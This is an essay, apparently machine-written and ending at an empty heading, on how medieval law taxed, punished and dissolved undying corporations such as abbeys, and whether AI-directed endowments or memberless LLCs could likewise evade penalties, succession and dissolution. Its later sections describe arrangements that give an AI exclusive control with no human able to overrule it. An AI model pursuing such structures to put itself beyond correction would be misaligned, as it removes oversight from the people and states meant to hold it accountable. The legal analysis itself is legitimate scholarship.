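# Perpetual corporate bodies under AI control: can they escape penalties, succession and dissolution?

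## What it meant that a corporation could not die, come of age or be attainted

A corporation is a legal person distinct from its members, and it continues when they die or leave. This made it a bad tenant in medieval England, where kings and lords relied partly on payments due when a landholder died, left a child as heir or committed a serious crime. An abbey or a cathedral chapter never did any of these things. There is now a similar worry about foundations, endowments and companies that have no fixed end date and whose decisions are made by an AI system. Would such a body escape penalties, inheritance and closure as the abbeys escaped their lords' claims, or do governments have other ways to control it?

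A legal person is any human being or entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. A foundation is a legal person built around a fund and a purpose, usually with no owners or members. An endowment is property that someone holds indefinitely so that its income serves a purpose, and it normally provides a foundation's funding. An AI-directed body is a legal entity whose decisions an AI system makes in practice, whoever owns it. Attainder was the loss of civil rights and property that followed a sentence for treason or felony, the class of serious crimes below treason.

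### What a mortal tenant was worth

After the Norman Conquest of 1066, the king claimed all the land in England and granted it to tenants. They granted parts of it to tenants of their own, so there could be several lords between the king and the person occupying the land. A tenant owed his lord regular services, which in the military tenures meant supplying knights. He also owed feudal incidents, which were payments and rights that the lord gained at events in the tenant's life. Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019), an encyclopedia article on corporate landholding, gives the Norman formula for the tenant a lord wanted as *homme vivant, mourant et confiscant*, a man who lives, dies and forfeits, but a corporation could neither die nor forfeit.

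When a tenant died, his heir paid the lord a "relief" to take up the land. If there was no heir, the land went back to the lord or the Crown, which was called escheat. When someone who held land directly from the king died, a royal official called an escheator received a writ and summoned a jury to establish what land the dead man had held and who his heir was. An abbot's death prompted no such inquiry, because the land belonged to his church. The thirteenth-century treatise attributed to the judge Bracton compares a religious house to a flock of sheep, which remains the same flock as animals die and others replace them, though no sheep inherits from another. The lord therefore received no relief, and the land could not escheat for lack of heirs, because the church needed none. The death of a human office-holder could still bring the Crown something. *The Crown as Corporation*, by the legal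 historian Maitland (1901), mentions lands that came to the king in right of a vacant bishopric.

A lord often profited more from an heir's childhood than from a tenant's death. If the heir to a military tenancy was under age, the lord took the land into wardship, acting as guardian and keeping the profits until the heir came of age. He also had rights over the heir's marriage, which he could sell. According to *The Crown and Feudal Obligations*, wardship and marriage did not apply to land held in free socage, the ordinary non-military tenure, so a lord lost most when a corporation acquired land that had owed knight's service.

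Accounts of this incapacity look contradictory, since some describe a corporation as never under age and others as never attaining majority. Under either description, the lord could not profit from wardship. Wardship began when a tenant died and his land descended to a child, and it lasted until the child came of age. A corporation such as an abbey did not die, so its land never descended to an heir and the lord had no ward, even if the abbey was considered a child for ever.

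The canon lawyers, who worked out the law of the Church, taught that a church was a perpetual minor. An English judgment of 1307 adopted this idea, along with the principle that infants should not lose their inheritance through careless guardians. The church's guardian was the priest in charge, checked by its patron and the bishop. Treating the church as an infant helped his successors recover land that he had let slip. Maitland found that lawyers of Edward II's day borrowed the idea for the Crown, which they declared to be always under age. By the sixteenth century, lawyers spoke instead of a king who is never under age, which was useful to anyone who wanted to uphold the land grants Edward VI had made as a boy. Perpetual infancy protected property from its managers and perpetual adulthood made the managers' acts binding, but neither doctrine was based on an institution's actual age.

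The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone, in a passage reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 3*, dated attainder from the judgment of death, or from a judgment of outlawry against someone who had fled a capital charge. The convict forfeited his property, and "corruption of blood" stopped anyone from inheriting from him or through him. An old *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, *Attainder*, describes the condemned man as "already dead in law". A traitor's land went to the Crown, while a felon's went to the king for a year and a day, to strip as he pleased, and then reverted to the lord by escheat.

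A corporation had no blood to corrupt, and lawyers came to hold that it could not commit treason or felony. Its members could, but the lord gained very little when they did. A monk who committed murder had no land to forfeit, because his vows had already made him dead in law and the abbey's estate was never his. This immunity spared a corporation from losing everything at once, but not from money penalties. Royal courts regularly imposed these on towns and other communities, and in 1429 the judges accepted that the king could collect such a penalty from the goods of the individual members.

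### A knight's fee over a hundred years

When an abbey held land, the king lost the reliefs that heirs paid on inheriting, because an abbey never died. In the second clause of Magna Carta (1215), King John promised that the heir of a knight who held directly of the Crown would pay, in the translation by The Magna Carta Project, "100 shillings at the most for a whole knight's fee", or £5. A knight's fee was an estate that owed the service of one knight. Suppose the holder of such an estate dies every 25 years and an adult heir follows each time. Over a century, the king collects four reliefs, worth up to £20, that he would not collect from an abbey.

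Under the next clause, an heir who had been in wardship took his land "without a relief and without a fine" when he came of age, so the king never had both the wardship and the relief from one heir. Suppose one of the four heirs is fourteen when his father dies, and the land yields £10 a year after the cost of his keep. The king then receives £70 over the seven years until the boy turns twenty-one, instead of a single payment of £5.

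| What happens in the century | King's receipts from the family | King's receipts from the abbey |
|---|---|---|
| Four deaths, each with an adult heir | 4 × £5 = £20 | Nothing |
| Four deaths, one heir aged fourteen | 3 × £5 + 7 × £10 = £85 | Nothing |
| The line fails, or the holder is a convicted traitor | The land itself | Nothing |

On the same invented figure, relief alone comes to four shillings a year, or 2 per cent of the income, which a king could do without. A single long minority brings in more than three times as much as a century of reliefs, and an escheat or a forfeiture returns the whole estate to him to keep or grant again. The large sums all came from irregular events, which an undying tenant removed. When the barons met at Oxford in 1258, they complained that land passing to religious houses permanently deprived them of wardship, marriage, relief and escheat. Edward I's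 mortmain statute of 1279 opens with a complaint, as Catholic Answers reports it, that services had been withdrawn from the defence of the realm and that lords had lost escheats.

Immortality explains only part of the lord's loss. A lay tenant could do similar damage by granting his land on to somebody else for a pound of pepper a year. If he then died and left a child as heir, his lord's wardship was worth only that annual pound of pepper. Religious houses did not always deprive a lord of soldiers either; in France they for a time sent a knight to do the service of a lay vassal. Bracton, who was sympathetic to gifts to the Church, thought that a lord in this position had suffered a loss but no legal wrong, since on paper he kept every right he had held before, although those rights depended on events that no longer occurred.

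### Who called the corporation immortal, and why

The lords' complaint was about money and did not depend on any theory of what a corporation is. Thirteenth-century English law barely had such a theory, and its lawbooks contain no general term for corporations. Bracton's examples of property belonging to a corporate community were theatres and stadiums, which he copied from Roman law and which no English borough had.

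The theory came from the Church. Innocent IV, a canon lawyer who was pope from 1243 to 1254, taught that a body such as a cathedral chapter counts as a single person by a fiction, a *persona ficta*. Canon law dealt with sin and damnation as well as crime, and a thing with no soul can neither sin nor go to hell, so it could only be a pretended person. Innocent further concluded that a corporation could commit no crime and no wrong. This was the most sweeping claim of corporate immunity in the medieval sources, but medieval courts did not accept it, and later theory also went against it.

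English lawyers had absorbed much of this vocabulary by the reign of Edward IV (1461–1483). They called the corporation invisible and immortal, and said that nobody could beat or imprison it and that it could not commit treason. But they were uneasy with the idea. In 1481 the abbot of Hulme sued the city of Norwich on a bond, and the city answered that it had given the bond while the abbot at the time was holding its mayor prisoner. The lawyers debated whether a body that nobody could imprison could plead duress, and most thought that the corporation itself could not. Counsel for Norwich replied that every body politic is made up of natural men, and that whoever locks up the head restrains the whole. That argument fits a city with a mayor, but it fits much less well where an AI system makes the decisions, because there may be no one whose imprisonment would matter.

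In his report of the Case of Sutton's Hospital (1612), Sir Edward Coke wrote that a corporation is "invisible, immortal, and rests only in intendment of law", meaning that it exists only in the law's understanding. Later lawyers repeat the phrase, and David Chan Smith counts the case among the oldest that Anglo-American corporate lawyers still cite (Legal History Blog, *Smith on the First Common-Law Corporation Case*, 2022). Thomas Sutton had endowed a home for the poor at the Charterhouse in London, a foundation in nearly the modern sense, and a royal charter incorporated sixteen governors, including Coke, to hold the property. The challengers objected that no hospital yet existed, so there was nothing to incorporate. Coke answered that a corporation is itself only an idea in law, so an intended hospital was enough to support its name.

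"Immortal" was thus a step in an argument about whether an institution can exist before its building does. Coke backed it with older authorities, which held that a corporation cannot commit treason, be outlawed or be excommunicated, and cannot swear fealty to a lord because it cannot appear in person. Those authorities were largely medieval, but the classification around them was newer. Maitland's essay *The Corporation Sole* traces to Coke's time the textbook rule that all persons are either natural or artificial, with corporations as the only artificial ones. The barons who complained in 1258 did not have this scheme, so their complaints should not be read as relying on it.

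The best-known statement of the doctrine is in Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), which calls perpetual succession "the very end", or purpose, of incorporation. All the members who have ever belonged or ever will, Blackstone wrote, "are but one person in law, a person that never dies", just as the Thames remains the same river while its water changes. The old *Britannica* article *Corporation* repeats the chapter at length, including a less-quoted part about how a corporation continues and ends. It had to elect new members to replace those who left, and it could end in four ways: by Act of Parliament, by the death of all its members, by surrender of its charter, or by forfeiture of the charter for neglect or abuse. Blackstone called this the corporation's "civil death". Its land went back to the person who had granted it, or to his heirs, and its debts vanished. So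 "never dies" meant that a corporation survived the deaths of individual members, though it could still be dissolved.

Parliament could also suspend this immortality when it caused problems, and nothing in the nature of corporations prevented it from doing so. Maitland gives the example of Lord Derwentwater, who was attainted after the rising of 1715 and whose barony of Langley passed to the king. The tenants there had by custom paid a fine whenever their lord died. Their new lord was the king in his "politick capacity", which in law never dies, so it seemed the payments might have ended for good. An Act of 1738 required the tenants to pay on the death of each king or queen as if he or she had been a private person.

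The old feudal complaint against corporations suggests three tests for an AI-directed body. The test for penalties, which correspond to attainder, is whether anyone can take something from the body when it breaks the law whose loss would change what it does. The test for succession, which corresponds to relief and wardship, is whether control or property ever passes to new hands at a moment when a state can tax or examine the transfer. The test for dissolution, which corresponds to escheat, is whether anyone has both the power and a reason to end the body, and who then receives what it held.

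## How rulers taxed, punished and ended bodies that could not die

English towns were trying to control landowners that never died well before the barons complained at Oxford in 1258. Church property in a borough usually paid no local tax, so every house that a citizen left to the monks increased the tax his neighbours had to pay. Gross (1907), in *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs*, found a charter for Okehampton from before 1162 that barred transfers of town land to religious houses or the clergy. In 1275 a royal inquiry listed 53 religious houses with property in Lincoln and its suburbs, worth about £196 a year in total. The citizens of London told the king in 1312 that religious orders and other exempt owners held a third of the city's rental and would pay nothing towards repairing the walls. Some towns on the Continent let the Church accept land if it either sold the land to a citizen within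 a year or paid the town's taxes on it.

### A ban that turned into a price

Lawyers used the term mortmain, or "dead hand", for the holding of land by a body that never dies. The first national rule against it, in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta, dealt with only one trick. A tenant gave his land to a monastery and at once took it back as the monastery's tenant. The monastery was now his lord, so it could later claim the land for itself by alleging an escheat or a surrender. The rule gave the land to the original lord if anyone tried this. According to the old *Britannica* article *Mortmain*, the monasteries' lawyers then found other ways to acquire land. The monasteries bought it from their own tenants, since any forfeiture would have gone to the monastery as lord, and took leases for a thousand years.

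Edward I's statute of 1279 was much broader, forbidding anyone to buy, sell or accept land by any method that would bring it into mortmain. In the text printed as Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, the immediate lord had a year to enter the land and keep it as his inheritance. If he did nothing, the lord above him had six months. If all the lords failed to act, the king took the land and granted it to someone who would perform services for the defence of the kingdom.

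The gift was still valid. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia* article on mortmain, the abbey owned the land until a lord enforced the forfeiture. The Crown therefore needed no inspectors, because the lord who had lost his feudal incidents could claim the whole estate if he noticed in time. The gift could stand if he did not notice or was fond of the abbey.

Edward soon preferred to charge for such gifts. From 1280, a donor could apply to the king for a licence and pay a fine to the Exchequer for it (Leeson, 2021, *Trading with the Dead*). In 1318 a York landowner called Thomas de Northfolk wanted to give a priest a rent of five marks a year (£3 6s. 8d.) to say a daily mass for his family. The king's chancery sent the local escheator a writ, printed in *The inquest ad quod damnun for the Northfolk Chantry* (Wright, 2012). It required him to ask a jury whether the gift would harm the king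 or anyone else, how many lords stood between Thomas and the king, and whether Thomas would have enough land left to pay his dues and serve on juries as before. Twelve jurors met in early November and found no harm. Much of the writ concerned Thomas because the Crown wanted to be sure that a living layman could still meet the obligations that the priest would not.

A large religious house could get a general licence to acquire land up to a stated yearly value. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, followed three houses in the fens of eastern England. Thorney Abbey got a licence in 1314 for land worth £20 a year and did not use it up until 1392. Crowland Abbey's licence for the same amount lasted from 1327 to 1398. At mid-fifteenth-century wages, £20 a year would have paid about three chantry priests, whom donors endowed to say masses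 for their souls.

These figures make the control look tighter than it was, because they leave out land acquired illegally. Jones found that Thorney's evasions ran "into scores" and made up a sizeable minority of the land it gained between 1279 and 1348. Earlier historians had thought such evasions were too few to change the general picture. The Crown caught some houses, and from 1312 it allowed them to count illegal purchases against their licences.

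The revenue from the licences is hard to estimate. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* held that they never became a recognised source of royal income in England, as they did in France. Later work on the royal records suggests otherwise, at least for the later Middle Ages, when kings increasingly used licences to raise money, although that was not their original purpose. The king set each fine at his discretion, so there was no standard price to multiply by the number of licences. That number is also uncertain, and Raban (1982), in *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church*, warns that no two scholars are likely to count the same total.

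### A man who could die on the abbey's behalf

Another remedy, used in France, was to give the lord a mortal tenant. The abbey named a man, the *homme vivant, mourant et confiscant* of the Norman formula, who counted as the tenant for the lord's purposes. When he died, the lord collected what was due on any tenant's death, and the abbey named somebody else. The word *confiscant* implied that the lord could also take the land if the man committed a serious crime. This was the hardest part to justify, since the man did not own the land.

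The stand-in only had to be human. He did not have to run the abbey or know its affairs, and a sensible abbey would choose someone young and healthy. Take the invented estate from the previous section, which yields £10 a year and owes a relief of £5. If each stand-in is named at twenty and lives to sixty, the abbey pays £5 every forty years, an average of 2s. 6d. a year. There is no wardship, because the land never descends to the stand-in's children.

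The French Crown raised far more money by selling permission outright, a practice called *amortissement*. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* dates the first of these charters to 1159 and reports that the price was sometimes a third of the property's value. If the same estate is worth twenty years' income, or £200, the price at that rate would be about £67. The stand-in's reliefs would take more than five hundred years to reach that sum. But the Crown could sell the permission only once, so after a king spent the £67, his successors could collect nothing further from the abbey for that land.

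The stand-in remained in use after kings began selling these charters. The king was paid for the charter, but the local lord had lost dues of his own, so he could still ask for compensation or for a stand-in whose death would make dues payable. French lawyers were still writing about the stand-in in the eighteenth century, in the same books that explained *amortissement*.

### Land held by friends of the abbey

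In England, lawyers for religious houses kept finding new loopholes in the ban, which Parliament or the king then closed. The sequence below follows the old *Britannica* article, except for the last row, which comes from Leeson.

| How a house got the land | Reply |
|---|---|
| The donor gives it and takes it back as the house's tenant | 1217: the lord takes the land |
| The house buys from its own tenants, or takes a very long lease | 1279: a ban on every method of acquisition |
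| The house sues for the land and the owner offers no defence | 1285: a jury decides who really has the right to it |
| The donor conveys it to friends, who hold it for the house | 1391: the house must get a licence or sell |
| The friends hold it for a long fixed term, such as 99 years | 1532: a limit of twenty years |

The fourth method was the most important. The donor conveyed land to a group of people called feoffees instead of to a monastery. The feoffees were the legal owners, but they held the land "to the use" of the monastery, which received the income. Although the group was not a corporation, it had most of the advantages of one. The feoffees were joint owners, so when one died the survivors kept the land and no heir inherited it. As long as they added new members before the last one died, no relief or wardship fell due.

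The use also had a serious weakness, because the ordinary royal courts did not recognise it. A monastery whose feoffees kept the rent could not sue them there and had to rely on their honesty or on the chancellor's court. Royal judges sometimes confiscated land held in this way even before Richard II's statute of 1391 brought uses under the mortmain rules. That statute covered guilds and towns as well as churches, and it dealt with monks who had been acquiring fields next to their churches by consecrating them as graveyards.

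By the sixteenth century laymen were using the same device on a large scale. A landowner who had conveyed his estate to feoffees owned nothing in law when he died, so the king got no relief from his heir and no wardship if the heir was a child. Henry VIII needed the money, and in April 1536, after the House of Commons had blocked earlier versions, Parliament passed the Statute of Uses. It treated whoever benefited from the land as its legal owner, so the king could again claim relief and wardship when that person died. The statute did not apply where the feoffees had active duties to perform, and lawyers developed the modern trust partly from this exception.

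The Statute of Uses worked by disregarding the undying group and dealing with the person who benefited from it. This remedy is good when a particular person receives the income, but much less useful against an endowment, whose income serves a purpose and which may have no owner whose death Parliament could act on.

### Punishing the abbot to reach the abbey

Rulers usually dealt with a bad head of a religious body by replacing him or putting pressure on him. *The Case of the Charter of London Stated*, an anonymous pamphlet of 1683, collects examples. Edward III removed the keeper of a hospital who had wasted its income. When a bishop of Norwich excommunicated a man for bringing a royal writ, the court ordered that the lands attached to the bishop's office be seized until he lifted the excommunication. Neither institution lost its property permanently.

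Henry VIII went further after monks from some of the larger abbeys joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a rebellion that broke out in the north of England in 1536. In 1537 the Crown executed the abbots of Whalley and Jervaulx, among others, for treason and took their abbeys' lands as if the abbots had personally owned them. It did the same with the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester at the end of 1539. Lander's *Attainder and Forfeiture, 1453 to 1509* calls the corruption of blood that came with attainder "the legal death of the family". Celibate abbots had no legitimate children to disinherit, so almost everything of value the Crown could gain from convicting them belonged to their abbeys.

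The legal objection is that a traitor forfeits only what is his, and an abbot held the land in right of his house. The pamphlet of 1683 contains a rule that supports this objection, although it was written to defend royal power. If the marshal of a royal prison held his post for life and let the prisoners escape, he forfeited only his own interest, and the post went back to the person who had granted it. On the same reasoning, an abbot's treason should have left a vacancy for the monks to fill. The Crown could have argued that the whole monastery had rebelled, since the pamphleteer also held that a corporation could lose its rights for a wrong its members committed when formally assembled. But the Crown would then have had to prove a wrong by the monks as a body, and it had only convicted individuals.

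The Crown kept the land anyway, and the executions had a much wider effect than the forfeitures. According to BiblicalTraining's *Dissolution of The Monasteries*, the monks' part in the rebellion led to precedents for both surrender and forfeiture, which the government used when it later decided to close all the houses. The abbot of Furness, whose monks were under suspicion, surrendered his abbey in 1537. An abbot who signed could expect a pension, while one who resisted risked execution, as had happened at Whalley. Fear and the promise of a pension could sway the abbot, though not the abbey itself, and his signature could end it.

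### Ending the body altogether

The suppression of the Knights Templar, a military order with estates across Europe, had already shown that perpetual succession gave little protection against a superior authority. Philip IV's officers arrested the order's members in France in October 1307. In 1312 Pope Clement V abolished the order by his own authority, without a verdict against it, and gave most of its property to the Hospitallers, a rival order. A corporation's land could escheat once the corporation was abolished, and in England the king and other lords claimed the Templars' land on that basis. A statute was needed in 1324 to direct the land to the Hospitallers.

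Closing the order also caused trouble for people outside it. Wright found that Thomas de Northfolk lost the first property he had set aside for his chantry because of some connection with the Templars, and had to replace it with another rent. She has not been able to identify the connection.

The Crown closed the English monasteries in stages. An Act of 1536 closed the smaller houses, broadly those with incomes under £200 a year. Many historians see it as a limited reorganisation, made without a settled plan to close the rest. The larger houses surrendered one by one between 1537 and 1540. The preamble to the *Act for the Dissolution of the Greater Monasteries* (1539) states that their heads had acted "of their own free and voluntary minds", which is hard to accept after the executions of 1537. By March 1540 no religious orders were left in England.

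The 1539 Act was necessary for legal as well as political reasons. A dissolved corporation's land went back to the donor or his heirs, so if the king had merely accepted an abbey's surrender, its donors' heirs might have claimed the land. Parliament removed that risk by vesting the property in the king.

An encyclopedia article, *Dissolution of the Monasteries*, counts 825 religious communities that Henry VIII dissolved in England, Wales and Ireland. Hicks, in *The rising price of piety in the later Middle Ages*, estimates that donors endowed far more perpetual foundations than this over nine centuries: about a thousand religious houses, another thousand hospitals and several thousand chantries. Many of these lasted until the Reformation. Parliament gave Henry the chantries' lands in 1545, in view of what he had spent on wars with France and Scotland, and the remaining chantries and many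 of the hospitals closed within a few years. Whatever the religious arguments for these closures, they brought the king a great deal of property, and he had been short of money throughout.

Private donors had meanwhile found a less drastic way to threaten a perpetual body with the loss of its funds. They named a rival to receive the endowment if the first institution neglected its duties. Leeson reports that in 1423 St Bartholomew's Priory in London accepted land on these terms to pay for Thomas Stowe's masses. If the priory failed, the land went to a fraternity at St Giles Cripplegate, and if the fraternity failed, it went to St Paul's Cathedral. This was probably the cleverest medieval remedy, because the fraternity stood to gain by catching the priory's neglect and, as a perpetual body itself, could keep watch long after the donor had died.

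### London and the question of warrant

Kings had long punished towns by seizing their "liberties", the privileges of self-government in their charters. After the citizens of Norwich fought a battle with the cathedral priory in 1272, Henry III's judges sentenced 34 people to death, and the king seized the city's liberties. The pamphlet of 1683 lists many similar cases. When men from Southampton fatally beat a man who was carrying out a royal order, the king took control of the town, fined it and raised its yearly payment to £20. Oxford lost its liberties after a riot under Edward III, and the university permanently acquired some of them. A town usually got its privileges back once it had paid.

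Charles II used quo warranto against London, a proceeding that required the holder of a privilege to show by what right he exercised it. Sir Robert Sawyer, the attorney general, brought the case in the autumn of 1681. He accused the City of levying money on people who came to its markets, under by-laws it had no power to make, and of printing a petition that blamed the king for obstructing justice by suspending Parliament. The Crown's interest was plainly political. In the same period, it was trying to force in its own candidates as sheriffs, the officers who chose London's juries.

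*The City of London's Plea to the Quo Warranto*, printed in 1682, argued that the misconduct of an officer or magistrate could not forfeit the City's liberties, which Acts of Parliament had repeatedly confirmed. The City's counsel added that the City might lose a toll or a market by abusing it, but that a corporation's existence was distinct from its privileges. This argument was strong, because if a corporation is a separate person from its members, it is not obvious why their offences should destroy it.

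Supporters of the Crown replied that the Common Council had voted for both the tolls and the petition, so both were acts of the City itself. The 1683 pamphleteer also disputed the claim that a corporation never dies. He wrote that corporations plainly have "their ortus and occasus" (Latin for rising and setting), and that the law calls them immortal partly because it presumes they will do nothing to forfeit their charters. He then asked what would become of a hospital of brothers and sisters if they all died.

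The Court of King's Bench decided for the king in 1683. Its judgment, reprinted in *Atrocious Judges*, a book of judges' lives, held that the king could seize a corporation such as London if it broke the trust placed in it to govern his subjects well. The judges thought either the by-laws or the petition was sufficient grounds. For the next five years, the king ran the City through officers he had approved or appointed.

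James II returned the charter in October 1688, when he was about to lose his throne, and in 1690 Parliament annulled the judgment as illegal and confirmed the City's rights for ever. Parliament objected to the Crown's treatment of London but did not declare corporations indestructible. The general principle of forfeiture for abuse survived, and Blackstone still listed it among the ways a corporation could end.

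### What the remedies needed in order to work

Nearly all of these measures targeted land. The 1279 statute could leave enforcement to the lord because land cannot be moved, so he could still enter a field a year after the monks had acquired it. English law was never as strict about other property. An Act of 1736 required anyone who gave land to charity to do so by deed at least twelve months before dying, but only six months before for government stock. By the early twentieth century, the *Catholic Encyclopedia* reports, people could leave money to charity by will without restriction, while corporations still needed a licence to buy land. The shares and bank deposits held by a modern endowment are much more like government stock than land.

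The Crown also needed people it could name. *The Forfeitures of London's Charter* (1682) recounts how kings since Henry III had imprisoned, deposed and fined the City's mayors, aldermen and sheriffs when they seized its charter. The surrenders of the 1530s depended even more on individuals, because each one needed an abbot willing to sign. If an AI system makes the decisions for a corporate body, there may be nobody in the abbot's position. Any person the law requires the body to name might have as little influence over it as the French stand-in had over his abbey.

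Finally, rulers had to be willing to act, and English rulers were not always willing. Henry III was generous to the Church and hardly enforced the 1217 rule, so his son had to start again in 1279. Mary I wanted to encourage the return of land to the Church after the dissolutions. In 1554 Parliament suspended the mortmain statutes for twenty years, allowing anyone to give land to a religious corporation without a licence.

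## The legal capacity an AI-directed body needs, and how far present law supplies it

An abbey could own land and defend it in court because medieval law treated the house as distinct from its monks. No AI system has that standing. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law addresses the question, it classes AI systems as objects rather than holders of rights. A founder who wants an AI to run an endowment forever therefore has to put it in charge of something the law recognises, such as a company, a trust or a foundation. American company law may already allow this. Foundation law, which seems the natural fit for an endowment, is usually stricter because most foundations need a board and many have a public supervisor.

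### What the entity needs and what the AI needs

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) deliberately defines legal personhood narrowly, to cover only basic legal functions such as owning a house or signing a contract, and not free speech or other constitutional rights. Under this definition, a perpetual AI-directed body needs at most six capacities, and the AI itself needs hardly any of them.

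The entity must be able to own property, but the AI does not need this capacity and is normally property itself. A founder can transfer the software and the servers to the entity, which then owns the AI that directs it.

The entity must also be able to make contracts, though software can negotiate them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, already validates deals made by "electronic agents" without treating them as persons. If the software makes a mistake, its user is still bound. The software is not an agent in the legal sense, because, as Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains, only a person can be an agent under American agency law. The AI's output therefore has to count as the entity's own act.

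A claimant must be able to sue the entity, since nobody can sue the AI. Michalski (2018) observes in *How to Sue a Robot* that robots are property, so an injured person must sue somebody else. The entity must also be able to respond, because a defendant that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests either programming the AI to hire a lawyer or retaining one from the start, with power only to defend claims.

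Every entity needs an authorised decision-maker, someone or something whose decisions count as the entity's own. Acting as that decision-maker is the one capacity the AI must have in some form. A company's governing document can supply it by providing that whatever a given program decides is the company's decision. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. Business owners already do something similar when they agree to divide profits by formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail, and their agreement makes the result enforceable. But many statutes reserve the top decision-making post for human beings.

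Some endowments also need a body that can hold trust property. A trustee legally owns assets that it must use for other people or for a charitable purpose, so it must be a legal person. An AI-directed company could be a trustee, though companies commonly need a licence to offer trustee services. A foundation that holds its own money for its own purpose does not need this capacity.

The last capacity is the ability to continue without members. It matters only for companies, because foundations usually have no members. A company's sole member can normally rewrite its rules or take its profits, so a founder who wants the AI's control to last would want the company to have no members, not even the founder.

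### Four ways to put an AI in charge

The mildest arrangement makes the AI an adviser to human trustees. The trustees remain the legal decision-makers even if they adopt every recommendation, though the AI would then direct the body in practice and no registry would show the change. Bayern and colleagues suggest watching how often managers consult the system and how often they cite its advice as the reason for a decision, because routine consultation can become deference. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, mentions that International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates, has used an AI as an observer on its board.

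In the second arrangement, a human board delegates powers to the AI and can take them back. The board's liability gives it a reason to pay attention. In Switzerland, company directors who properly delegate management to other people are liable only if they fail to choose, instruct and monitor those people carefully. Bayern and colleagues warn that Swiss courts might refuse this protection to directors who delegate to an AI, and hold them liable for its decisions as if the decisions were their own. Fagan still expects human checking to dwindle. For example, once tax software is better than any tax specialist, a board might satisfy its duties by checking that the latest version was installed.

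Trials of AI-run businesses have used delegation of this kind. *Project Vend* describes one from the spring of 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and at one point Claude told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Much stronger models have since appeared, but the legal position does not depend on the model's ability. The AI is not a party to the shop's contracts, so a supplier with an unpaid bill would have to pursue the people or companies behind the shop.

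In the third arrangement, the entity owns the fund and signs the contracts, but its governing documents give the AI exclusive control and leave no human with a practical power to overrule it. In the fourth, the AI is itself a legal person, able to own the fund in its own name and perhaps to sit on other bodies' boards.

Only the fourth arrangement needs new personhood law. Chesterman thinks most states could pass such a law, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could tell crash victims to claim from the car, which owns nothing. The Institute for Family Studies' *artificial intelligence and theories of personhood* likewise lists shielding AI companies from liability among its objections. These are good reasons to reject the fourth arrangement, but a founder who can get the third has little need for it. An entity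 that an AI controls completely can already do nearly everything an AI with its own personhood could, including shield the people who set it up.

### The company whose only member leaves

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out a way to achieve the third arrangement in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form that is largely a creature of contract. Its owners are called members, and a private document called the operating agreement sets out who decides what. Bayern describes four steps:

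1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as an autonomous system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the hardware the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The first and third steps are routine. American courts enforce agreements much vaguer than a promise to do whatever a program decides, so the second step should survive an objection that it is too vague to enforce. The main dispute is over the fourth step.

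The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states base their law, provides that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, reads this as a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement does not replace it. New York's statute is more explicit, giving a memberless company 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. If the agreement set a period of five hundred years, the founder's departure would not end the company until that period had passed.

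The best-known critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who wrote a series of online essays and then *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer first objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He adds that the statutes refer throughout to members and managers who run the company, which implies that it must have some. He also argues that an operating agreement cannot override the model act's rules on when a company must dissolve.

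Bayern's replies on the wording are mostly convincing. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute expressly covers companies that have no members. The model act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that any member exists. The 90-day rule is also not on the act's list of dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change. Virginia goes further than New York, since its statute lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

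Bayern's argument is weakest on the purpose of these provisions. The companies that start without members are mostly "shelf" companies, which lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. The grace periods cover the time after the last member dies or leaves. A judge could accept everything Bayern says about the text and still hold that "such other period" allows a longer gap between members, but not a company that is meant never to have one again.

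Nevada law shows how close the question is. According to FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*, a company there must have at least one member at all times after it starts business. This supports Scherer's position because it is an operative rule, not a definition. But the rule is subject to another section, also published by FindLaw, which gives a memberless company 180 days or whatever other period its documents provide. Fagan reads the model act much as Bayern does but concludes that entities without human managers are probably prohibited and that their position after 90 days is uncertain.

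Scherer also objects more broadly that courts would find the scheme absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern answers with a hypothetical case in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and go to court. It is hard to say what they have lost. It is also unclear whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money as well if the judge dissolved the company. By then the company may have made thousands of other deals, all with people who had no complaint.

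This is a fair point about neighbours, but Bayern's example is a harmless robot. A court would be much more willing to act if a state's attorney general brought the case after a fraud, and the attorney general would not have to justify his interest in it. Bayern accepts that the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company. His claim is only about what the statutes permit. The law professor Lynn LoPucki's warning that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises is an argument for changing the statutes, which Bayern agrees legislatures could do.

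### Members who cannot interfere

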